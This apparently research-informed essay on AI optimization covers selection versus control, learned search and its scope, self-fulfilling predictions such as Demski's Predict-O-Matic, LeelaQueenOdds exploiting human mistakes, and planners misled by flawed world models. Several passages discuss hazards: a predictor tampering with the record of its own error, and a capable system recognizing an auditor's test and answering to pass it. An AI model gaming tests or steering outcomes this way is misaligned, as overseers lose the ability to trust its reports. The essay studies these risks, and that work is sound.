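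Control follows a single path through the world, and each step has real effects. A heat-seeking missile, for example, repeatedly reads its sensors and adjusts its course. It cannot fly one route, score the result and then try another. Each adjustment also changes which routes remain open, and the full result is known too late to correct the course.

AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits in a space of possibilities. This works well for selection, since the options and their scores are available to compare. But a controller such as a guided missile follows only one path, so anyone measuring it has to decide which other paths it could have taken. They may also have to guess its target, because a controller need not represent its target anywhere.

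Demski tried several ways of making the distinction between selection and control exact and found a problem with each. Someone playing a row of slot machines with fixed odds can try any machine at any time, as in selection, but Demski counts this as control because every pull costs money. Perhaps control has to perform well throughout, while selection needs only a good final result. Evolution does not fit that rule, because Demski considers it selection even though it never stops to deliver a final answer. Demski came to suspect that selection and control are two ways of analyzing a system, and admitted to being "somewhat confused" about the matter.

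### Two yardsticks for one system

A chess program needs both kinds of analysis. It is a controller because it plays one game and cannot take a move back, but it chooses each move by comparing many continuations that never happen on the board. Demski thinks that putting a search inside a controller is the best way known to make the controller powerful, and gives two measures of the resulting system: how well it chooses high-value options within its model, and how well it achieves its goals in the real environment.

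The two scores can be far apart. Suppose a delivery robot's map shows 1,024 routes to a customer, and the search scores them all and picks the quickest. Within the model, narrowing 1,024 routes to one is 10 bits of optimization. But a bridge on that route closed this morning, and the detour makes the trip slower than 511 of the other routes would have been. On the real streets, the robot's choice is barely in the better half, which is 1 bit. A stronger search would not have helped, because this one had already found the best route on the map. Even the 1-bit figure is partly guesswork, since the robot drove only one route and the times for the other 1,023 have to be estimated.

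A thermostat has the opposite profile. It compares no options, so it has no score as a selector, yet it keeps the room warm.

Chess engines score well on both measures if somebody moves their pieces, yet they are harmless. Both measures assess how well a system achieves its goals, whatever those goals concern. Explaining why a chess engine is harmless requires looking at the scope of its search, which covers only the game.

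### Searching a map and searching the territory

The researcher John Wentworth thought the important difference was whether a search compares options in a model (a search in the map) or in the world (a search in the territory).

In Wentworth's example, a person has a pile of rocks and a reference weight, and must find the heaviest rock that does not exceed the weight. To search the territory, the person picks up the rocks one at a time, uses a balance scale to reject any that are too heavy, and keeps the heaviest of the rest. To search a map, the person first weighs every rock, enters the numbers in a spreadsheet, and makes the same comparisons there. Both searches use the same algorithm, but the spreadsheet search ends with a number, and someone still has to go and find the rock.

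A map takes work to make but serves many purposes. A person can record the rocks' weights in a spreadsheet before knowing what the task will be, then use it to find the lightest rock or a set of rocks with a given total weight. Searching the territory, by comparing the rocks directly on a balance scale, requires fewer assumptions. The scale has to work, but nobody can mistype a weight or match it to the wrong rock. One reader added that the mapmaker has to guess what to record, since a list of weights will not help anyone find the most beautiful rock.

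Another reader doubted that the distinction was real, because a spreadsheet is also physical and the same information is just stored elsewhere. This is physically correct, and even a computed square root of two is stored in real memory cells. But the objection matters less for safety, because rearranging numbers is very different in practice from rearranging rocks. Many systems do some of each. A missile might fly to the right area by satellite navigation and then find its target with its own sensors.

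### Finding the biggest rock and acquiring it

Peter Barnett, an AI safety researcher, applied a similar distinction to trained networks in *Thoughts on Dangerous Learned Optimization* (2022). A network asked to find the biggest rock in a list of sizes can search the list and output the answer. A network whose goal is to acquire the biggest rock has to look for rocks in the world and get hold of one, perhaps against its owner's wishes. Barnett saw no strong argument that the list search is dangerous. It looks for the word or number that best meets a criterion, and does not change the world to meet it.

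Hubinger argued on AXRP that once a network selects its output from a large space by some criterion, that criterion has become a kind of objective. Barnett could accept this step in Hubinger's argument and still ask what the objective is about. For example, finding the largest number in a list is an objective, but power and money would not help achieve it.

Barnett expected the type of training to affect whether a network develops goals about the outside world. In supervised learning, a network learns to reproduce correct answers. A preference for simple solutions might well favor a general search procedure there, but Barnett could not see why such a goal would develop on top of it. In reinforcement learning, a network takes actions and learns from the rewards that follow, so pursuing goals in its environment is a good way to earn them. Barnett considered misaligned goals a real danger in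 these systems.

Barnett admitted to being confused at the start of the post and was not sure that the distinction was real, partly because developers can also train a language model by reinforcement learning. It seemed odd that two methods of teaching nearly the same task should produce such different results. Barnett tentatively explained the difference by suggesting that reinforcement learning may reward a network for effects that unfold over time. Developers now routinely train language models with reinforcement learning and deploy them as agents, so the reassuring half of the argument covers fewer systems than it did in 2022.

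Barnett also doubted that networks divide neatly into optimizers and non-optimizers. The same network might search on some inputs and not on others, and a learned search might fail on unfamiliar inputs, as other learned skills do. That would make a badly aimed search less dangerous, but this protection weakens as networks generalize better.

### Whether the line is visible from the inside

Wentworth's rock example suggests that an auditor cannot make Barnett's distinction by recognizing an algorithm, since the same comparisons can run on numbers or on rocks. One commenter in a related discussion imagined two networks that both contain A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. In one, A* is a subroutine. Other parts of the network choose subgoals, give them to A* to solve and carry out its answers. In the other, A* controls the whole network. Its states describe the world, its steps are real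 actions, and the network carries out the first step of the best plan.

An auditor would need to trace what goes into the search and what happens to its output. Finding that the search is a subroutine would not show that the network is safe, because the part that chooses the subgoals might be using a harmless route-finder to pursue something dangerous.

Barnett later helped to write a more exact test. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training*, separate goals about future outcomes from constraints on present behavior. They use mutual information (MI), which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

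Outcome goal: MI(early actions; success | later states) ≤ ε

Constraint: MI(later states; success | early actions and states) ≤ ε

Here ε is a small number, and the bar means "given that we already know". Acquiring the biggest rock is an outcome goal because once we know who has the rock next week, learning how they got it gives us no more information about whether the goal was achieved. Naming the biggest rock in a list fits the constraint formula because once we know the list and the answer, nothing that happens next week can change whether the answer is correct.

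The formulas clarify the distinction but do not show an auditor where to look. Barnett and Gillen suggest defining the information from the standpoint of an outside observer with an approximate model of the AI system, so the result depends partly on that observer's model. Rajcic and Søgaard raise a similar concern about formal accounts of goal-directedness in general, which they think may show only how well a formal model fits the system. They propose studying how goal-directed behavior emerges in simulations. Arghal, Chen and colleagues, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, test behavior and also examine the network's internals, partly because an agent that has a goal may still lack the ability to achieve it.

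There may also be no sharp line between selection and control. Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) uses Demski's distinction to compare a chief executive, who keeps a company on course, with a student who has to choose among plans for becoming one. A commenter replied that the student is also doing control, because the student gets only one career. The commenter thought the difference was how much one has to rely on a model. A dancer who learns six dances and asks a coach to pick the best relies only on the coach's taste resembling the judges', while a dancer who picks before learning any of them also has to predict how well each will go. Another reader of Ngo's essay no longer saw a sharp distinction between an AI system that does tasks and one that has values.

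### Whether a search for hard answers stays confined

The main challenge to Barnett's 2022 post came from a commenter who drew on Yudkowsky's arguments. The commenter suggested that people can easily call a search benign without imagining what it would be like if it solved hard problems. One can describe a giant table that lists the right response to every input, but nobody could build it entry by entry, so some process has to produce the responses. The commenter argued that, in practice, a process that matches a powerful optimizer on one set of problems will produce something that also optimizes powerfully in many other areas.

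Barnett replied that a powerful search could still remain internal. A question-answering system given an unfamiliar question would probably answer it, well or badly, and Barnett thought it would be very strange for the system to start changing the world instead. He made an exception for a model that developers reward for keeping a good conversation going. What that model writes affects what the person writes next, so it has already learned to influence part of the world, and in a new situation it might influence it in the wrong direction.

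The reply works for questions whose answers do not depend on what happens later. Many useful problems are not of this kind, and by 2024 Barnett was emphasizing them. Barnett and Gillen consider projects on the scale of curing cancer, where people can describe success only by its outcome because nobody knows the steps in advance. The obstacles are also new and varied, which favors working out actions on the spot, as Hubinger and colleagues argue in their case for search. Barnett and Gillen conclude that an AI system able to do such work must choose its actions by whether they lead to the outcome, though they allow that constraints may still limit how it gets there.

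In a discussion of the argument, a reader objected that designing a fusion rocket could be more like chess, because the system could work from general principles without choosing its designs for their effects on the real future. One reply was that a good design is one that works when somebody builds it, so the system has to consider things like weaknesses in the metal. The two sides then agreed that the system might judge its designs in a hypothetical world that resembles ours only as far as the engineering requires. This would keep the search narrow but make the system less useful, since it could not deal with obstacles that its designers had left out. The reader also accepted that a system able to run its own experiments would be dangerous.

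### Where the three views part

The disagreement between judging by inner structure, by outcomes and by scope comes down to five questions:

- What can the search represent and score? Scope plays no part in Hubinger and colleagues' definition, and Flint looks instead at what the whole system affects. For Barnett in 2022, this question largely settled whether the search was dangerous.
- How accurate is its model? An inaccurate model lowers a system's score in the real environment, and Flint's test would register the failure. For Hubinger and colleagues, the failure is no comfort if the objective is bad.
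- How strong is the search? Their definition of an optimizer sets no minimum. Judged by outcomes, strength matters only if it makes the system better at reaching its target, and judged by scope, a very strong search of a list is still a search of a list.
- Does the search decide what the system does? The argument from inner structure assumes that it does. An outcome test can skip the question, but anyone judging by scope has to follow the result through the rest of the network.
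- What happens as the system becomes more capable? Barnett's 2022 post expected a search for answers to remain one. Shah thought that more capable systems might be harder to correct, and Barnett and Gillen expect the hardest tasks to require the pursuit of outcomes.

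## Searches that ignore the effects of their own outputs

A chess engine doesn't represent the effects of its output on the world, so it can't prefer a move because of what happens after the move appears on a screen. This will reassure anyone who judges a search by its scope, and the same reasoning would also reassure them about any other search that ignores the effects of its output. The reasoning works well for chess engines, but it is less reliable when a system's outputs come back to it as data or when its training favored outputs that influence people.

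### What a chess engine represents

An engine usually receives a position as a line of text. Lc0 (2023), the team behind the engine Leela, published this line for starting a game in which White has only one knight:

rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/R1BQKBNR w KQkq

The parts between the slashes are the rows of the board, starting from Black's side. Capital letters stand for White's pieces, small letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares, so the 1 in the last row marks the missing knight. The w means White moves next, and KQkq means both players may still castle on either side. The full format also records whether a pawn can capture en passant, a capture available for one move only, and how long ago the last capture or pawn move was. The engine also keeps a list of earlier positions, because a player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time.

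Call all this the state, s. For each legal move a, the rules of chess give the next state, T(s, a), including any change to the records: a king that has moved, for example, loses the right to castle. If V stands for the engine's score for a state, including all the further look-ahead, the engine's choice is

a* = the a that maximizes V(T(s, a))

Printing the move has many other effects. A person reads it and picks up the queen, the opponent may panic, and a spectator may win a bet. R(w, a) denotes what actually follows when the engine prints a and the whole world is in state w. To favor moves for their effects on people or on its own power supply, the engine would need at least a rough estimate of R, but it computes only T.

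*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that traditional models of rational action treat every agent somewhat like this, as if it stood outside its environment and knew exactly how the environment would respond. Programmers can build a chess engine this way because T is a function that the engine can run on any move. An agent that is part of the world has no such function for the world, and any model it uses has to fit inside that world.

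### A test for blindness

An experimenter can test whether a chess engine ignores the world outside the board by keeping the position the same, changing something off the board, and checking whether the engine's move changes. Suppose the experimenter wires the board so that a queen landing on h5 cuts the computer's power. The engine will still move its queen to h5 whenever that move scores highest. It will also choose the same move if a child takes over from the opponent, or if somebody promises to give a million dollars to charity if the engine loses.

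Some outside changes, such as less time on the clock or an overheated processor, can change the engine's move by making it examine fewer positions. But they would do this whatever its moves caused outside the game. The experimenter should therefore change what follows from one particular move, then check whether the engine becomes more or less likely to choose it.

The test can also be too easy to pass, because a program can't respond to a change that never reaches its input, even if it would respond strongly to the information. The experimenter has to supply the information in a form the system can take in. A chess engine can't take "queen to h5 cuts the power" as input, but a language model can read it. An agent built on a language model and told to win at chess may also be able to act on the computer as well as the board.

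A blind search can still contribute to harm. If a tournament player copies an engine's moves and is banned for cheating, the engine's output helped cause the ban. But the ban is a by-product, because the engine did not rank moves by how likely they were to get anyone banned. Harm of this kind can be large if many people act on the same output.

### Two roads and a thousand drivers

Suppose 1,000 drivers make the same trip every day and can take either of two roads. Road A takes 20 + n/50 minutes when n cars use it, and road B always takes 30 minutes. A route planner uses yesterday's traffic to recommend the faster road.

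| Cars on A | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 250 | 25 | 30 | 28.75 |
| 500 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 30 | 40 |

On the first day A is empty, so the planner sends everyone there and the trip takes 40 minutes. On the second day it sends everyone to B because A took 40 minutes the day before. That leaves A empty, so on the third day it sends everyone back to A. The average trip over each pair of days is 35 minutes, five minutes longer than if everyone had ignored the planner and stayed on B.

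The search compares both options and correctly picks the faster one for a single driver, who would get through an empty A in 20.02 minutes. But 1,000 drivers receive the same advice, and the planner does not model this. A faster computer would not help, because the search already compares the only two options.

The same thing can happen on a larger scale. *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas* describes a program that repeatedly moved simulated trips to whichever route had been faster in the previous run. Traffic swung back and forth in several places, especially around a large intersection. When the swings became too strong, the researchers threw out the latest plans and moved a smaller share of trips.

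This remedy also works on the two roads. If a random tenth of the drivers follow the planner each day and the rest repeat yesterday's choice, the number of cars on A eventually alternates between about 474 and 526. The trip on A then stays within about half a minute of 30 minutes, even though the planner still ignores the effects of its own advice. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) reports a similar result for drivers who receive out-of-date information. In its two-road model, the swings could grow until both roads were congested, but withholding the information from some drivers reduced the risk, as did averaging travel times over a longer period.

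The planner can also take its own influence into account. In the simulations of *Realizing Wardrop Equilibria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009), drivers chose between a main road with a stalled vehicle on it and a bypass. Travel times oscillated strongly when drivers chose a route based on current travel times. The results were better when they used a forecast based on the number of vehicles already on the main road as they set out.

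A planner for roads A and B could go further and score every way of dividing the drivers between them. If its goal is a split where no driver would gain by switching roads, called a Wardrop equilibrium, it will send 500 cars to each road. If its goal is the shortest average trip, it will send 250 to A and 750 to B. The drivers on B then travel for five minutes longer than those on A, and the 2009 paper notes that drivers could consider such a split unfair.

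This improved planner is no longer blind, because it chooses its advice based on the effects the advice will have. It still isn't alarming, because it deals with only two roads. But blindness made the original planner bad at its job, and developers will often have the same reason to remove it from other systems. A safety argument that depends on blindness may therefore stop holding when developers make a system more useful.

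### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it expects them to default. The high rate makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts often have the opposite effect, making the predicted outcome less likely.

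Developers usually deal with this by retraining the predictor on new data. If θ stands for the predictor's parameters, retraining picks

θ_new = the θ with the least average error on the data that θ_old produced

Taking the influence into account would mean picking

θ_best = the θ with the least average error on the data that θ itself produces

In the first line, the training procedure compares candidates on fixed data, as if its choice had no effect on what happens next. The route planner makes the same assumption, and retraining can fail in the same way. In one example from the paper, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates forever between forecasts of 1 and 0, each as wrong as possible.

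Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles down if the influence is weak enough. Their condition is

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the parameters change, γ measures how sharply the error curves upward around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change. When the condition holds, retraining converges to a stable predictor, one that best fits the data it produces.

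A stable predictor differs from the one with the least error overall. The paper illustrates this with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. For one choice of parameters, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%, so a forecast of 70% raises the chance to 74%.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Real chance of heads | Average squared error |
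|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, first round | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Blind, after many rounds of retraining | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Minimizes error with its influence included | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

Retraining moves the blind forecaster's forecast from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, and finally 75%, where it is accurate. By then the forecast has raised the chance of heads by five points, although the forecaster does not model this influence. The forecaster in the last row overstates the chance of heads by almost seven points but still has the smallest error, because its forecast pushes the coin further toward heads and makes each flip easier to predict. Because this forecaster models its influence, minimizing error alone leads it to steer the coin.

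A stable forecast can also be a bad one. A commenter in a discussion of such feedback described a grocery store that orders stock based on its sales forecast. If 200 customers want a product but the store forecasts 100 sales, it will stock and sell only 100. The forecast will look perfect, and retraining on the sales figures will never correct it.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows how to measure a predictor's influence without looking inside it. In the simplest case, the average outcome is a fixed part plus b times the forecast. The value of b is positive when forecasts fulfill themselves and negative when they defeat themselves, and retraining settles if it lies between −1 and 1. Three forecasts in a row are enough to calculate it:

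b = (third − second) / (second − first)

For the coin this gives (74.8 − 74) / (74 − 70) = 0.2, the one-fifth influence in the set-up. For road A, where the planner expects 20 minutes, then 40, then 20 again, it gives −1, and the swings never shrink. The calculation assumes that nothing else changes between retrainings. If a road closes, the result combines the closure's effect with that of the forecasts. Hardt also proves that a penalty on large forecasts can make retraining settle even when the influence is strong, though the resulting forecasts need rescaling.

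### The Predict-O-Matic

Demski explored the same problem in a 2019 short story about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine that learns to predict whatever people ask about. If people trust it, predicting that stocks will rise can make them rise, and predicting a fall can make them fall. Either prediction would then be correct, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the machine gives. An intern in the story concludes that it will have to choose between such predictions somehow.

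A mathematician in the story doubts that the machine will find them. Training moves each answer toward what happened, whereas reinforcement learning would reward the machine for an answer's results. The forecasts could therefore cycle, as the route planner's do. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, in which a trader can profit by secretly causing an event that nobody else expects. Demski later explained that none of the characters was meant to be right and that it was very uncertain how such a system would really behave.

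Readers then argued about whether the machine would need to recognize itself. One suggested that it might model the Predict-O-Matic as just another object in the world, in which case it would have no particular tendency to look for self-fulfilling answers. Another replied that training favors simple networks, and that a network is simpler if it uses one description of its prediction process both to make predictions and to model itself, instead of storing two.

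Self-recognition may not be necessary, though. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes a machine that predicts the effects of another predictor, which is predicting the effects of a third, and so on. Each layer can bring the answer closer to one that would come true if announced. Repeated use can have the same effect without these simulations. In Demski's example, a person often asks the machine what they will do, and tends to do what it predicts. The person's behavior becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and the next forecast reinforces it. By Flint's definition, the machine and the person together might count as an optimizing system, even if the machine alone never searches for ways to influence anyone.

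Whether the machine favors self-fulfilling answers should depend on how developers train it. If its answers during training go only to an automatic scorer that compares them with fixed records, influencing people cannot improve the score. One participant in the debate expected a machine trained this way, and then not trained further, to have little tendency to seek self-fulfilling answers. They expected training to favor such answers if earlier answers could affect later data.

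*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* suggests that even a machine trained on fixed records could, if sufficiently capable, work out how to influence its data without ever having practiced. This requires an objective that influence would serve. "Give accurate answers" and "make the recorded error small" may earn the same score in training, as maximizing light and maximizing button presses did in the lamp example. But only the objective of making the recorded error small gives the machine a reason to tamper with the record. Another commenter thought training was unlikely to produce that objective, because it requires a detailed model of the computer on which the machine runs. So training on fixed records removes the direct reward for influence, but it does not guarantee that the machine will ignore the effects of its outputs.

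### Chess networks that exploit human mistakes

LeelaQueenOdds is a version of the chess engine Leela that starts the game without its queen. An ordinary engine plays badly from this position because it evaluates moves against the best replies. Against those replies the position is hopeless, so the engine passes up attacks that would often work against people.

The developers changed both the network and the search. Kaufman (*One million games by LeelaOddsBots*) and other project members explain that they start with a strong Leela network and train it on games in which one side plays a piece down against networks that imitate people. They have used 100,000 to 500,000 games for each new network. The network learns to play handicap chess for one side and human-like chess for the other, so the search can look for moves that people are likely to answer badly.

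Longer searches create a problem because they also find better replies for the imagined human. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) solves this by limiting how much the opponent's side of the search can improve. The search treats each opposing position normally until it has visited that position a set number of times. It then freezes the share of visits that each reply has received and draws all later replies at random in those proportions. If the limit is five visits and three of them went to a blunder, the imagined opponent keeps making that blunder 60% of the time, even after further search shows how bad it is.

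Joshi tested both kinds of search against a fixed opponent, with Leela playing without its queen:

| Positions searched per move | Win percentage, ordinary search | Win percentage, frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

More searching eventually hurt the ordinary version, because its imagined opponent became much stronger than the real one. With the frozen opponent, more searching kept helping. T is the same in both columns because the rules of chess are the same, and only the replies that the search expects differ.

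This approach works against very strong players. According to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura only drew a match of very fast games against LeelaQueenOdds. A related bot gives up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which titled players tried to score more than half the points against it over 30 games in a row. Several grandmasters tried, but only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest, succeeded, with a score of 20 to 14. The games were short, and people do better against these bots when they have more time to think.

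The bots often win with moves that a perfect opponent would punish. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this to playing rock-paper-scissors against someone who always picks rock. Always choosing paper wins, but would lose to anyone who noticed and switched to scissors. Similarly, Leela avoids trading pieces even when this worsens its position, and aims for arrangements of pawns that few people have experience with.

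Järviniemi needed more than 50 games to beat LeelaQueenOdds once at the fastest speed, and described the experience in 2025. The bot seemed to attack weaknesses that Järviniemi could sense but do little about. Järviniemi also found the games addictive, because each loss seemed to come down to one silly mistake, and compared this to the near misses that keep gamblers playing.

LeelaQueenOdds would still pass the test for blindness. It has no information about who is playing or how they feel, so it runs the same search against any two people who reach the same position by the same moves. The search can exploit human weaknesses without representing a human being, because training raised the value of positions that human-like opponents handled badly.

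That skill is limited to winning at chess, because training rewarded nothing else. The addictiveness seems to be a by-product. But if developers had rewarded the network for how many more games people played afterwards, it might have learned to choose moves that keep them playing, even with only the board as input. An auditor who looked only for a model of people inside the network would miss this.

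### Finding out whether a searcher is blind

If a search is hand-written, an auditor can read the code for T and check whether the predicted next state includes anyone who receives the output. A trained network has no such code, so the auditor would have to find where, if anywhere, it represents the consequences of an answer. They would then have to alter that representation and see whether the network's ranking of answers changes.

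The coin example suggests a way to test a forecaster without inspecting its internals. The experimenter takes a forecaster that has been publishing forecasts for some time, stops it from learning, and tells it that its next forecast will be kept sealed. A sealed forecast cannot influence the coin, so the chance of heads is 70%. A blind forecaster that has reached 75% through retraining will still forecast 75%, because it has only absorbed the effects of its past forecasts. A forecaster that models its influence will switch to 70%. Its published forecasts then show what it uses that model for. It will publish 75% if it aims to be accurate and 83% if it aims for the least error.

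A capable system might recognize the test and give the same answer both times. The auditor would also need to know how training scored the system's outputs, especially whether people had reacted to them before they were scored. If so, training could have favored outputs for their effects on people, as it might with a chess bot trained to keep its opponents playing. Passing the test would not rule this out, even if the system had not recognized it.

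## Planning with a wrong model of the world

A chess engine's model is exact but covers only a game. A robot that plans its way around a kitchen has a model of part of the real world, and some of that model's predictions are false. Its plan can still succeed if the model is right about everything the plan depends on, even if it is wrong about much else, and a plan that fails can still break things. The model's errors are therefore less reassuring than some people think. They reason that plans based on false predictions will fail, so the robot will achieve little whatever its objective is.

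### How errors add up along a plan

Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and a single wrong prediction spoils the plan. If the mistakes are independent, a 10-step plan has about a 60% chance of succeeding (0.95^10), and a 50-step plan about 8% (0.95^50). In practice, a robot can sometimes recover from a wrong prediction, but one early error can also ruin every later prediction, because each prediction builds on the previous one.

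The computer scientists Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a general version in 2002, called the simulation lemma. It limits how far a model can misjudge a policy, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, write it as

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ × ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

- V(s) is the total reward the policy really earns from state s, and V̂(s) is the total the model predicts. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1.
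- γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away counts γ^t as much as one now. Roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps matter, so 0.9 means about 10 steps and 0.98 about 50.
- ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward.
- ε_T is the largest error in the predicted next state, measured by the L1 norm. For every possible next state, take the gap between the model's probability and the true one, ignore its sign, and add up the gaps.

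Suppose an action always leads to one state, but the model gives that state a probability of 95% and another state 5%. The L1 error is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. With perfect reward predictions and γ = 0.9, the model's estimate of a policy's value can be off by at most 4.5, and no policy can earn more than 10. With γ = 0.98, the lemma's limit on the error is 122.5, which is uninformative because no policy can earn more than 50.

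Lobel and Parr trace this to the usual proof, which adds a fresh ε_T of error at every step until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They instead follow the overlap between the true and predicted states, which after t steps is at least

(1 − ε_T / 2)^t

For an L1 error of 0.1 this is 0.95^t, which gives the same 60% after 10 steps and 8% after 50. Their limits on the misjudgment are 3.1 out of 10 and 35.5 out of 50. They construct a case that reaches the limit, so nobody can lower it without further assumptions.

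A planner compares policies, so its model's errors about two policies can combine. Suppose the best policy would earn 8 but the model predicts 5, while another would earn 3 but the model predicts 6. The planner picks the second and earns 5 less than it could have. This loss can never exceed the sum of the model's errors about the two policies, which here is 3 + 3 = 6.

The lemma assumes a limit on the model's error in every state, but a learned model is usually accurate only near its training data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore gives a second version of the lemma with two terms, one for the model's error and one for how much the policy differs from the one that collected the data. The second term can be large because a search can choose a policy very different from the one that collected the data.

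### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose every plan is truly worth 0, and the model's estimates have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate.

| Plans compared | Average estimate for the chosen plan | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 |

This is the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler (2006) described for business decisions. Selection introduces the bias even though each estimate is unbiased on its own, because a plan can rank first by being good or by having a large error in its favor.

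The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figure for the disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. The chooser still picks the best of the three 73% of the time.

Searching still helps despite the curse. If the true values of 100 plans also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking plan will have an estimated value of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8. That is half of what the planner expected, but much better than the 0 expected from a random plan.

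*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends pulling each estimate toward the value expected beforehand, and pulling noisier estimates harder. In the last example this means halving every estimate, which corrects the forecast but leaves the same plan ranked first. The choice can change when some estimates are noisier than others. An estimate of 2 with noise of 0.5 shrinks to 1.6, while an estimate of 3 with noise of 2 shrinks to 0.6.

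### Why it can help to plan less far ahead

Longer plans cost more computing time, which is the usual reason for keeping them short. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, found a second reason that would apply even if computing were free. Let γ* be the discount factor that defines the real task and γ a smaller one that the planner uses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planner's loss is at most

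R(γ* − γ) / ((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAP / δ) / 2n)

R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of times each action appears in the data for each state. P is the number of policies that are best under at least one possible model, given the rewards.

The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and it is zero when γ equals γ*. The second is the loss from planning with a model learned from limited data, and it grows with γ, partly because P does. A planner that considers only the next reward has just one candidate policy, barring ties, while a very far-sighted planner with 10 states and 2 actions has at least 256. The optimizer's curse gets worse as the number of candidates grows.

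Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems of that size. They learned models from 5 to 50 short records of random behavior, planned with different values of γ, and scored the resulting policies in the true problem with γ* = 0.99. In a typical problem, the loss fell and then rose as the planner looked further ahead. The best γ increased with the amount of data but on average stayed well below 0.99.

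Later work adjusts the horizon to the situation. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the horizon for each state according to the accumulated model error nearby, and *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) uses a longer horizon where the model's uncertainty is lower.

### Two earlier experiments

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) trained simulated robots partly on experience predicted by a learned model. Starting from states the robot had actually visited, the model predicted the next few steps. On a hopping robot, predicting a single step kept much of the benefit. Predicting 200 steps worked less well, and 500-step predictions were too inaccurate to learn from. The best schedule increased the prediction length from 1 step to 15 during training.

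With short rollouts, the robot did not seem to exploit the model's errors. Predicted and real rewards rose and fell together, and the model tended to underestimate reward across the tasks. The researchers also used several models instead of one, which probably helped.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own model instead of receiving the rules, in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They scored versions of it on eight tasks, using a scale where random behavior scores 0% and the full program scores 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead in training and did not search when tested scored 46.7%. Full search during training raised the score to 90.3%, and searching during the test as well raised it to 100%.

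More search at test time did not keep helping. With 625 simulated continuations per move, far more than in training, the median score fell 4.7 points below the normal program's. Errors that build up in the model are one possible cause, and inaccurate value estimates are another. When the researchers gave the program the true simulator and a search that tried every action evenly, performance collapsed. Such a search reaches strange positions that were rare in the training of the program's value estimates, and a perfect model doesn't correct those estimates. Go programs also have blind spots, even though the rules give them an exact model.

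### Searching longer and doing worse

Today's robot planners often use a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change. The model usually works with a compressed description of the camera image, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran a standard planner of this kind on 148 problems in which an agent must pass through a door in a wall. The planner draws 300 random sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. It normally repeats this 30 times. The researchers carried out the planner's current plan in the simulator after every round.

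The plan worked on 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 rounds, and 28% after 60 rounds in a longer run. Meanwhile, the model's predictions kept improving. The planner had found a working plan for 122 problems at some point, but for 64 of them it later replaced that plan with one that failed.

The optimizer's curse explains much of this. At round 10, about 85% of a predicted difference between two candidates appeared in their actual outcomes. By round 20 only 44% did, so the planner was choosing mostly on the model's errors. By Demski's two measures, the search was getting better inside its model while getting worse in its environment.

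The researchers traced the errors to the training data. The pictures showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving one. The network learned both and passed the usual accuracy checks. The search then settled on actions that were far too large.

Not every planner does this. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and search method. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%, and two lost none.

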